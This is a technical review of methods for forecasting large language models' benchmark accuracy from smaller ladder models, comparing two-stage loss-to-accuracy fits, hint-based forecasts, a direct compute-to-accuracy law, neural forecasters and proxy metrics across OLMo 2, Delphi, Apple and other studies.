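A loss that tracks accuracy more closely can be harder to forecast. Task loss leaves out information that determines whether the model is right, but it changes a great deal as models grow and follows a simple curve. TaskCE includes that information, but it also keeps much of what makes accuracy hard to forecast. A developer can't choose between them from stage two alone, because TaskCE had the better average in that stage but the worse average end to end.

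A related trade-off appears when developers use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often various scores from small models correctly predicted which of two corpora would give a model with 1 billion parameters the higher accuracy. At most small scales, the probability of the correct answer did at least as well as accuracy or any score that penalised wrong answers. So did the summed probability of all the options, even though that sum rises when wrong answers become more probable. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high sum may indicate that the model has seen text on the benchmark's subject.

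Once the small models had at least a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that penalised wrong answers generally did better than the two simpler scores. This crossover may come at a different point when forecasting accuracy, which is a harder problem than choosing a corpus. But the OLMo 2 targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, well outside the range where taking wrong answers into account helped.

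## Benchmarks on which small models score at chance or near zero

If every ladder model is guessing, stage one can still work, but stage two has no slope to extrapolate.

### Two curves through the same flat scores

Suppose the ladder models reach task losses of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 on a four-option benchmark, and stage one correctly predicts a loss of 0.7 for the target. Both curves below are sigmoids with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness k of 12, close to the value fitted to HellaSwag for OLMo 2. They differ only in the loss at their midpoint.

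| Task loss | Midpoint at 0.8 | Midpoint at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (small model) | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 1.3 (medium model) | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1.2 (largest ladder model) | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| 0.7 (target) | 82.6% | 42.4% |

On the ladder models, the curves differ by at most 0.6 points. The sampling error of a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 points at this accuracy, so we can't tell from the scores which curve is right, even though their forecasts are 40 points apart. Fixing the floor and ceiling in advance doesn't help, because both curves already share them. The forecaster needs to know the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and the "breakthrough" tasks among the 46 present the same difficulty.

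Van Adrichem and colleagues got an extreme forecasting error with the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A sigmoid fitted to the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. In much larger samples, the two small models solved about 0.2% and 0.7% of the problems. At those rates, the 600 answers the team sampled from each model for the forecast would contain about one and four correct ones, which is so few that they barely constrain the curve.

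In statistics, the Rashomon effect occurs when many different statistical models fit the same data about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies this effect in scaling laws, using data from several published ladders. One way to reduce it is to leave out the models that score at chance, as researchers at Apple do when they forecast accuracy directly from compute. This only works if enough models in the ladder score above chance.

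### MMLU in the multiple-choice format

Bhagia and colleagues also forecast the OLMo 2 models' MMLU accuracy in the multiple-choice format. Models beat guessing in that format only once they have several billion parameters, but the largest ladder model has 1.3 billion. The team therefore fitted stage two to early checkpoints of the target models.

In both target models' training runs, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at chance at first, then rose rapidly, then grew slowly and steadily. The rapid rise came at the same point in the run on every benchmark plotted. This suggests that the models were learning to match an answer to its letter, since they would be unlikely to learn school science and social reasoning in the same few thousand steps.

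| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise | Around step 70,000 | Around step 20,000 |
| Checkpoints used for stage two | Steps 170,000 to 450,000 | Steps 50,000 to 150,000 |
| Length of the full run | 928,000 steps | 596,000 steps |
| Share of the run needed | About 50% | About 25% |
| Relative error of stage two | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| End-to-end absolute error | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

The 13B model processed twice as many tokens per step, so the two rises came at almost the same compute, roughly 1.2 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is six or seven times that of the largest ladder run. With only two models, the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a somewhat larger ladder model might have got past the flat part.

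No sigmoid fits all three phases, so the team used only checkpoints from the slow final phase. They also had to fit a separate curve for each model, because the two models had different accuracies at the same task loss. For the 7B model, the errors of the two stages partly cancelled. A 3.0% error is more than 0.75 points at any score above chance, but the end-to-end forecast was within 0.3 points.

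These errors are among the smallest for any single benchmark, but the forecasts extrapolated much less. They extended a run to two or four times its current length, while the ranked-classification forecasts covered an 80-fold or 200-fold gap in compute. The checkpoints needed for stage two took about 15 and 19 times as much compute as the entire ladder. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to finish a run but not whether to start one. Bhagia and colleagues also had the full accuracy curves when they chose the range of checkpoints, and someone halfway through a run might choose a different range.

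### GSM8K on the Delphi ladder

Marin, an open project for training language models, built and openly published Delphi, a ladder of models for forecasting. Will Held and the Marin community described it in a May 2026 post, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOPs to train. According to Marin's model card, *About Delphi*, the team used 300 times less compute than that run to forecast its final loss, registered the forecast in advance, and came within 0.2%.

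Stage one was less accurate with a different curve. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the usual Chinchilla formula to Delphi's 81 smaller runs and tested it on seven larger ones. The average error was 0.149 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), about eight times the 0.018 of Marin's own forecast for the same carefully standardised ladder.

Marin also forecast accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOPs score near chance on such tests, so Held fitted the second stage, from loss to accuracy, to models outside the Delphi ladder. Meta had done something similar with Llama 2 models, but those were weaker than the model it wanted to forecast. Some of Held's outside models were already better than the largest Delphi model.

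The model card doesn't give the errors of the accuracy forecasts, but van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the GSM8K forecast. For the loss linking the two stages, they used bits per byte on the benchmark's worked solutions. When they fitted both stages to the ladder alone, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points.

Adding 11 outside models to stage two produced a good sigmoid, but the forecasts were still poor when several of the larger Delphi models were held out. The errors now came from stage one, and they had a large effect on the forecasts because the largest model is near the steepest part of the sigmoid. A developer training a model better than any published one would also have no outside models to add.

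### Making the benchmark easier by degrees

Van Adrichem and colleagues' own method is to give the small models help and measure how their accuracy changes with the amount, called the hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark. In an invented problem in the style of GSM8K, a baker fills six trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. The worked solution, without its final answer, is "Six trays hold 72 rolls. Selling 50 leaves 72 − 50."

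The team tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of the solution in the prompt, and H is the share of it that the model sees.
- Masking shows the solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the share of words left visible.
- Logit mixing adds a stronger model, called the teacher, which has the full solution in its prompt. For each token, the evaluator adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's scores. H can exceed 1, and at high values the teacher effectively writes the answer.

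For each kind of hint, a single formula describes accuracy as a function of both model scale and hint level:

Acc(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count if the compute is unknown. σ is the same function as in the TaskCE curve. A and B are the upper and lower limits of accuracy, and F is a floor below which accuracy can't fall. β₁ sets the effect of scale, β₂ the effect of hints, and β₃ the position of the rise. A hint of size H has the same effect as increasing C by H × β₂/β₁, so the formula treats a small model with hints as equivalent to a larger model without them.

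An invented case with A = 1 and B = F = 0 shows why this helps:

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 0.0% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 0.1% | 12% | 50% |

The unhinted scores are too close to zero to use. But raising H from 0.5 to 0.7 improves accuracy as much as ten times the compute does, and the four hinted scores are enough to solve for β₁ = 2, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = −47. Setting H = 0 and C = 23 then gives a forecast of 27% accuracy for a model with 10^23 FLOPs.

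The weak point is the assumption that hints and scale trade off at a constant rate down to H = 0, where the small models' scores can't confirm it. With logit mixing, lines of equal accuracy on Delphi are nearly straight and parallel, as the formula requires, but with masking they flatten near the floor.

Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that a hint can improve a forecast only if its effect depends on something besides the model's unhinted accuracy. For example, if the evaluator replaced a share H of a model's answers with the correct ones, two models that both score zero without help would have identical scores at every hint level, even if one were much closer to solving the problems. A partial solution is a useful hint because a better model can do more with it.

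### The GSM8K forecasts with hints

The Delphi experiments cover 12 compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs and the first 256 problems of the GSM8K test set. Without hints, every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. With half the words of the solution visible, every model at or above 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%.

With logit mixing and only models with up to 10^20 FLOPs, the formula forecast the largest model's accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the team added models with up to 10^22 FLOPs. When the team fitted the sigmoid to only the three smallest models, its forecast was too high instead.

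Nine forecasts with logit mixing, each from a different number of small models, had an average error of 3.3 points, so the 3-point result is typical. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. But all nine forecasts are for one target model, trained once, and a sample of 256 problems has a sampling error of up to 2.7 points relative to a longer test.

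Truncation and masking were less reliable when used separately. Below 10^22 FLOPs, the Delphi models scored at most 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. For targets with more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. The team averages the two, which works well on Delphi partly because the errors have opposite signs.

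Giving a model more attempts can also serve as a hint. The team tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The resulting forecasts were generally better than the ordinary sigmoid's but worse than the average of truncation and masking. Repeated attempts also take a lot of compute at low accuracy, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts to solve a problem once.

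### Which pairs the median error covers

Van Adrichem and colleagues also forecast the largest models of several post-trained families on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. Across GSM8K, AIME and HLE, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of truncation and masking beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons, though these reuse the same few families with different numbers of fitted models.

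The main comparison covers five pairs of model family and benchmark: Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. The team left out pairs in which every model scored zero, because the forecast would be trivial, and pairs in which every model scored above zero. In the second rule, "zero" must mean "near zero", since even the smallest Qwen2.5 model solves a few AIME problems. The paper's appendix covers three of the other pairs.

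| Pair in the appendix | Scores without hints, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on AIME | 13% to 75% |
| Qwen2.5 on HLE | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Gemma-3 on HLE | 2.0% to 2.8% |

Leaving out the two flat HLE pairs makes the task easier in one respect, because scores were already known to rise in the five main pairs. A developer who has seen only near-zero scores doesn't know whether the next model will score higher, and predicting a rise that never comes would be as much of an error as missing one.

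The ordinary sigmoid's 21-point error is also easy to beat. Always forecasting zero would miss by about 11 points for Qwen3 on HLE, 12 for Qwen2.5 on AIME, 23 for Gemma-3 on AIME and 26 for Delphi. An error of 4.3 points is a large improvement, but it would still be about 40% of Qwen3's score on HLE.

### What the hints require

The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K includes these, but for AIME and HLE the team had frontier models write the solutions, then had a model remove the final answers. They used 176 of HLE's 2,500 questions, since each question had to be text-only, have a free-form answer, and be solvable by a frontier model. A small developer can therefore use hints to forecast when its models will reach an ability that stronger models already have. Hints are much less useful for forecasting when any model will first solve a benchmark, unless people write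 the solutions.

Logit mixing, which gave the best Delphi forecasts, also needs a teacher with the same tokenizer as the model it helps. Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could be the teacher. For most of the post-trained families, the only candidates were larger models from the same family, which made poor teachers. On AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same hint, because their own logits favored particular tokens less strongly and the teacher's logits decided the output more often.

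The forecasts also depended on training several copies of the small models. Marin had trained most of the ladder with a single random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and other random choices. Van Adrichem and colleagues added runs so that every budget below 10^23 FLOPs had three seeds. The average error of the nine logit-mixing forecasts was 3.3 points with the added runs and 10.2 points with only the original seeds.

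### Loss thresholds and random seeds

Researchers disagree about why accuracy stays flat and then rises. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues attribute this pattern to a threshold in the pretraining loss. They compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. On some benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, and then improved. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score.

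If this is right, a forecaster who knows the threshold can use stage one to predict when a model will cross it. But if every model in the ladder has a loss above the threshold, the ladder doesn't show where the threshold is, and a value measured on other models may not apply to a different training corpus or tokenizer. The OLMo 2 results suggest that loss alone doesn't always predict accuracy, since the 7B and 13B models had different multiple-choice accuracies at the same loss. That comparison used task loss on MMLU, though, so it doesn't directly contradict a threshold in pretraining loss.

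In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute many sudden gains to differences between random seeds. Working mainly with small models on synthetic tasks, they found that runs of the same size could fall into two groups, one that learned the task and one that didn't. As models grew, the share of successful runs changed gradually, but a series with one run per size could show a sudden jump.

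Suppose a run scores 65% if the model acquires a skill and 25% if it doesn't, and the skill appears in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs at three increasing model sizes. The average score rises from 29% to 45% to 61%. A developer who trains one model per size sees either 25% or 65% each time, and may place the jump between those scores at the wrong size.

The larger errors with single-seed Delphi models fit this account, but they would also fit ordinary scatter around one average. Distinguishing the two would take many runs at each model size, which is affordable for small models but not for the target model. Even a perfect forecast of the average could miss the developer's single run of the target model by 20 points or more.

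### Forecasting groups of similar questions

A benchmark's average can also look flat or irregular because its questions become solvable at different model sizes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, group questions by how small models' success on them changes with scale. They set aside the groups without a usable trend, fit a curve to each of the others, and combine the results into a forecast for the predictable part of the benchmark. They then use another function to convert this forecast into a score for the whole benchmark. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they report an average error of 1.36% across eight benchmarks.

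This goes further than choosing the 16 steadiest MMLU subjects because it forecasts the full test. But the last step, which converts the forecast for the predictable questions into a full-test score, has to account for questions that no small model can answer. If 60 of 100 questions are predictable and the forecast for them is 80%, the model would get 48 right, and the other 40 questions could bring its score to anything from 48% to 88%. The low average error suggests that the relation between scores on the predictable questions and on the rest was stable for this model. That relation is less likely to hold on a benchmark where small models fail nearly every question, since few of its questions would be predictable.

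## Forecasts that skip the loss or replace it

When a two-stage forecast misses by ten points, the benchmark may be hard to predict, or the loss may be a poor predictor of it. Forecasting the same benchmark with another method helps show which. Researchers at Apple fitted accuracy directly to compute and predicted ARC-Challenge, which had the worst of the OLMo 2 forecasts, to within a point. Two groups have since replaced the average loss with more detailed measurements. For some benchmarks that looked unpredictable, the accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on the method, but a few are hard to predict with every method researchers have tried.

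### A direct law from compute to accuracy

In 2023, OpenAI made an early forecast of GPT-4's performance without using loss. It fitted a power law to smaller models trained with 1,000 times less compute and extrapolated the average log pass rate on HumanEval. It noted that models could get worse at individual problems as they grew, even while the average improved smoothly. Developers don't usually publish the average log pass rate, which can differ from the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but its average log pass rate corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

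*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a December 2025 study by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, recounts that forecast and proposes a law for the ordinary score:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is training compute in FLOPs, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately to each benchmark. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so accuracy approaches 100%. With very little compute, Q approaches zero, which is wrong for a multiple-choice test. For those benchmarks the team therefore replaces Q with

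Q′ = (Q − chance)/(1 − chance)

which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. To measure chance, the team averaged the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOPs.

Here is an invented benchmark with four options, on which −log Q′ halves whenever compute grows tenfold (α is about 0.3):

| Training compute | −log Q′ | Q′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 4 | 1.8% | 26.4% |
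| 10^20 FLOPs | 2 | 13.5% | 35.2% |
| 10^21 FLOPs | 1 | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| 10^22 FLOPs | 0.5 | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| 10^23 FLOPs | 0.25 | 77.9% | 83.4% |

Two constants are enough to produce an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A plain power law in accuracy can't produce this shape, because its slope against compute can only decrease. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the Apple models' accuracy curves bend upwards at low compute and flatten at higher compute.

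The law has the same form as a scaling law for loss, except that it has no constant like E for the error that would remain with unlimited compute. This assumes a perfect score is possible. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so the team also gives a version with a lower maximum score.

Scores close to chance are a problem for the fit because small changes in them cause large changes in −log Q′. In the example, a score one point lower at 10^19 FLOPs would change −log Q′ from 4.0 to 5.3, while the same drop at 10^22 FLOPs would change it only from 0.50 to 0.52. For scores below chance, −log Q′ is undefined. The team therefore fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

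### Errors on twelve benchmarks

The study includes 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main forecasts, the team used a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. It fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on larger runs, with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

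The training data contained 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics, which made it possible for the small models to learn GSM8K and the programming tasks. Models that the team trained on C4 alone scored no better than chance on mathematics and code, but the law still fitted the eight tasks on which these models scored more than 10 points above chance.

For comparison, the team fitted the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) of Caballero and colleagues, a more flexible formula that joins two power laws with a smooth bend and has six constants instead of two. In the table, SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions, WebQS short factual questions and LBPP programming tasks.

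| Benchmark | Direct law, absolute error (points) | Direct law, relative error | BNSL, absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.3% | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% | 5.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.4 |
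| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 |

The direct law has the lower average error, but each formula is more accurate on six benchmarks, with SciQ almost a tie. BNSL's average error is higher mainly because of larger misses on ARC-Easy, GSM8K and Winogrande. Its extra constants help on LAMBADA and WebQS, so the two-constant law probably doesn't match the true shape of every curve. The two-constant law may do better on average simply because it has fewer constants to estimate badly.

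The SciQ result is weaker evidence for the law than the ARC-Challenge result. The errors imply that the large models scored about 93% on SciQ, which leaves little room for a large miss. They scored about 52% on ARC-Challenge, near the steepest part of the curve for a four-option benchmark, and the law was still accurate to within a percentage point.

Bhagia and colleagues' two-stage forecasts missed HellaSwag by only 1.2 and 2.1 points over much longer extrapolations, yet HellaSwag has the second-largest error under the direct law. Ranking benchmarks by how well the direct law predicts them would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by the OLMo 2 errors.

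Krajewski and colleagues also extended the law to repeated attempts at a programming problem. For a given model, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and it falls faster for models with more training compute. They fitted this to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs of training compute. The average error on the remaining results was 2.8 points.

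### Direct and two-stage fits on the same runs

The Apple team then made two-stage forecasts from its own runs, using negative log-likelihood as the loss between the stages. It tried a straight line and a logistic (sigmoid) curve for stage two. R² below measures how well each method fitted the smaller runs.

| Method | Absolute error on larger runs (points) | Relative error | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
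| Direct law | 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| BNSL | 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% | 0.974 |

The direct law's error is 1.5 points here but 2.0 in the table of twelve benchmarks, although the paper describes both figures as averages over all benchmarks. The 1.5 seems to be an average over only ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag, the five benchmarks on which the team used accuracy corrected for answer length. Averaging those five gives 1.5 points for the direct law and 2.0 for BNSL. It also reproduces the relative errors and their standard deviations to within rounding, so a coincidence is very unlikely.

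The comparison between the direct law and a two-stage fit covers only five multiple-choice benchmarks. It leaves out both programming tasks and GSM8K, on which the direct law did worst, so it gives no evidence that the direct law predicts better when the model writes its own answers. Task loss is harder to define for such answers because, for example, a correct program can take many forms. Skipping the loss therefore has a practical advantage there.

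Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger two-stage errors to compounding, since stage two can amplify a mistake in the predicted loss. They say the two-stage fits often described the smaller runs better than the direct ones, and point to ARC-Challenge, where the logistic version fitted better than BNSL but extrapolated badly. On average, however, both direct formulas fitted the smaller runs more closely. The logistic version's R² of 0.974 is still high, so a developer would have had little warning of a 4.7-point error. Some of that error may come from a worse choice of curve, whether or not errors also compounded.

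The comparison may also favour the direct law for other reasons. The direct law has a measured floor and a fixed ceiling, while the two-stage logistic version has to estimate both from the data. The team describes the 5-point cut-off only for the direct law, so the two-stage fits may have included the noisier low scores, which would have put them at a disadvantage. However, BNSL has no fixed ceiling and still beat both two-stage versions. Skipping the loss therefore probably did help on these runs, though it is hard to separate its effect from that of the choice of formula.

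Several losses, including task log-likelihood, loss on web text and the Brier score, tracked accuracy about equally well, with R² mostly above 0.95. The team therefore tested only one in its forecasts and concluded that developers can choose whichever is most convenient. But losses that describe small models almost equally well can still lead to very different forecasts for a large one. The OLMo 2 forecasts are a strong example, since switching from task loss to C4 loss removed most of the error on ARC-Challenge.

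### Why the single-step fit did worse on OLMo 2

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried skipping the loss, and came to the opposite conclusion. They merged their two formulas into one:

Acc(N, D) = a/(1 + e^(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))) + b

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The expression in the inner brackets looks like the Chinchilla formula, but it no longer has to match any measured loss. The merged fit had a larger prediction error on four of the eight benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa). On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't depend on model size at all, so the fit clearly failed. Bhagia and colleagues concluded that a single step is less robust than two.

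The two studies set very different tasks for a direct forecast.

| | Apple | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the direct formula | 2 | 7 |
| Input | Compute | Parameters and training tokens |
| Training tokens per parameter, fitted runs | 20 | 20 to 200 |
| Training tokens per parameter, targets | 20 | About 570 and 380 |
| Largest target compared with the largest fitted run | Up to 6.7 times the compute | About 80 and 200 times |
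| Compute of the largest fitted run | Up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs | About 2 × 10^21 FLOPs |

The most important difference is probably the number of constants. To fit a direct formula, Bhagia and colleagues had to estimate seven constants from the final scores of 16 ladder models. In their two-stage method, the second stage could also use about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from checkpoints. A direct formula can't use those checkpoints in the same way, because a model partway through a long run, with its learning rate still high, isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

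Forecast error can also grow with the distance extrapolated. Suppose the largest fitted run scores 35.2% on a four-option benchmark, the true α is 0.30, and the forecaster's fit gives 0.25. The forecast is then 2.6 points too low at 6.7 times the compute and 5.8 points too low at 200 times. Apple's small errors therefore don't show how the direct law would have done on the OLMo 2 targets.

The Apple forecasts also required much more compute relative to the target. A single run at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs uses more compute than the entire OLMo 2 ladder (5.2 × 10^21) and about 15% as much as the largest Apple target. The OLMo 2 ladder used 3.2% of the compute of the 7B target and 1.3% of the 13B's. The OLMo 2 test is therefore closer to the situation of a developer who wants a forecast using little compute before starting a run.

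Krajewski and colleagues partly address the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters with another version of the law:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They held out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs, compared with 0.9 on the fitted ones. This is good evidence that the direct approach can work for longer training, although 160 tokens per parameter is well below the 380 and 570 used for the OLMo 2 targets.

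They also repeated the main forecasts with different compute limits on the fitted runs. The direct formulas were generally more stable than the two-stage ones as the limit changed. However, the direct formulas only became reliable once the fitted runs passed a certain amount of compute, which differed between benchmarks. Forecasts that skip the loss still need ladder models that have started to learn the task.

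The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Bhagia and colleagues showed that a seven-constant formula is hard to fit to 16 models, while the Apple team showed that a two-constant formula works well when it is fitted to many more runs and extrapolated only a short distance. Nobody appears to have fitted the two-constant law, with its correction for chance, to the OLMo 2 ladder and checked it against the 7B and 13B models. That would be a much fairer test than comparing the published errors.

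### A neural network instead of a fitted curve

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University released in January 2026, also drops the fixed formula. Its co-authors include Lourie and Cho, who had found regular scaling on only 39% of tasks. The team argues that no simple family of curves can describe tasks that improve, level off or get worse, and that the average loss discards useful information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts most tokens moderately well and the other predicts some very well and others badly.

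NeuNeu is a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, trained to forecast the rest of a model's training run from its beginning. It takes in the model's benchmark scores so far, the compute used between those scores, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual validation tokens. It then predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point in the run.

NeuNeu was trained on 144 DataDecide runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training corpora. It was then tested on new runs, predicting the last 80% of each from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average validation loss into accuracy, even though the curves used the true future loss and so had no stage-one error.

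The paper reports these averages over 66 tasks, but 57 of the tasks are MMLU subjects and the other nine are separate benchmarks. Weighting the published errors by these counts reproduces both averages to within about 0.01 points. MMLU therefore makes up 86% of the weight in each average, and the logistic curves were hardly better than a constant guess on MMLU.

The next table gives the errors in points for each benchmark. "Constant" always predicts the average score from the training runs, and "scores only" is a version of the network that receives no token probabilities or losses.

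| Benchmark | Constant | Logistic | Scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Social IQa | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Winogrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
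| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The scores-only network forecasts most benchmarks nearly as well as NeuNeu. With the same weighting, its average error is about 2.1 points, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement over the logistic curves doesn't require token probabilities. Most of the benefit seems to come from the earlier scores of the model being forecast, which the logistic curves don't use. The probabilities help more on HellaSwag and PIQA, where they cut the remaining error by almost half.

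Another version of the network received the average token probability at each checkpoint. It did worse than the scores-only network on eight of the ten benchmarks. This fits the team's view that the average is a poor summary, though it could also mean the network learned patterns from the average that didn't carry over to new runs.

The tests included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that isn't a pure transformer. The logistic curves had about four times as much error on these models as on new random seeds of familiar ones. Part of that gap probably comes from fitting the curves to models with different training data. A developer would normally avoid this, so the logistic method would probably do better in ordinary use.

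NeuNeu also estimates its own uncertainty, which most of the fitted curves do not. The range between its 10th and 90th percentile predictions contained 77.6% of the measured scores, close to the intended 80%. But it needs data from the first fifth of the target's training run, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

### Measuring a model on worked solutions

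In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) keep a simple curve but replace the loss it starts from. They give the model a worked solution from a human expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when it is given the previous ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints use worked solutions for a similar reason, but they require the model to produce an answer rather than only read the solution.

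The team uses ten measures for each token. They include the ordinary loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, whether that token is among the top one, two, three or five guesses, and how uncertain the model is. Eight weighting schemes then give more or less influence to certain tokens, such as rare ones. Each combination of a measure m and a weight w gives one proxy metric, the weighted average

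Φ = Σ(w × m)/Σw

for a total of 80.

For example, suppose the solution is "The core is mostly iron" and a model's top guess is right for every word except "iron". Its unweighted score is 80%. If "core" and "iron" have a weight of 1 and the other three words have a weight of 0.2, the score falls to 62% because the model missed an important word. Task loss on the answer "iron" would measure only the last word, and C4 loss would mostly measure unrelated text.

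The team tested accuracy forecasts on checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-3-7B, a later model from Ai2. For each benchmark, it chose a proxy metric using only the early checkpoints, fitted a power law to predict accuracy from that metric over the first 80,000 steps, and tested the curve at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. It compared this method with an exponential curve that predicts accuracy from web-text loss and a sigmoid that predicts it from compute. The table converts the paper's errors, such as 0.003 and 0.094 for HellaSwag, from fractions to percentage points.

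| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Cross-entropy loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

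The proxy metrics have less than half the average error of either alternative, but they are the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the best method on the other five. That is reasonable for BoolQ, PIQA and Social IQa, but hard to accept for ARC-Easy, where their error is 4.9 points and the best method's is 0.1, or for OpenBookQA, where the errors are 6.9 and 0.0. The 0.0 is surely luck on a 500-question test, but 6.9 points is about three times OpenBookQA's sampling error.

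All these results are for one checkpoint of one model. The last column is a complete forecast, because compute is known in advance. The other two columns seem to use the proxy metric and loss measured at the final checkpoint. If so, they include only the error in converting those measurements to accuracy, and the proxy metrics' advantage over compute would shrink once a developer had to forecast the metric as well.

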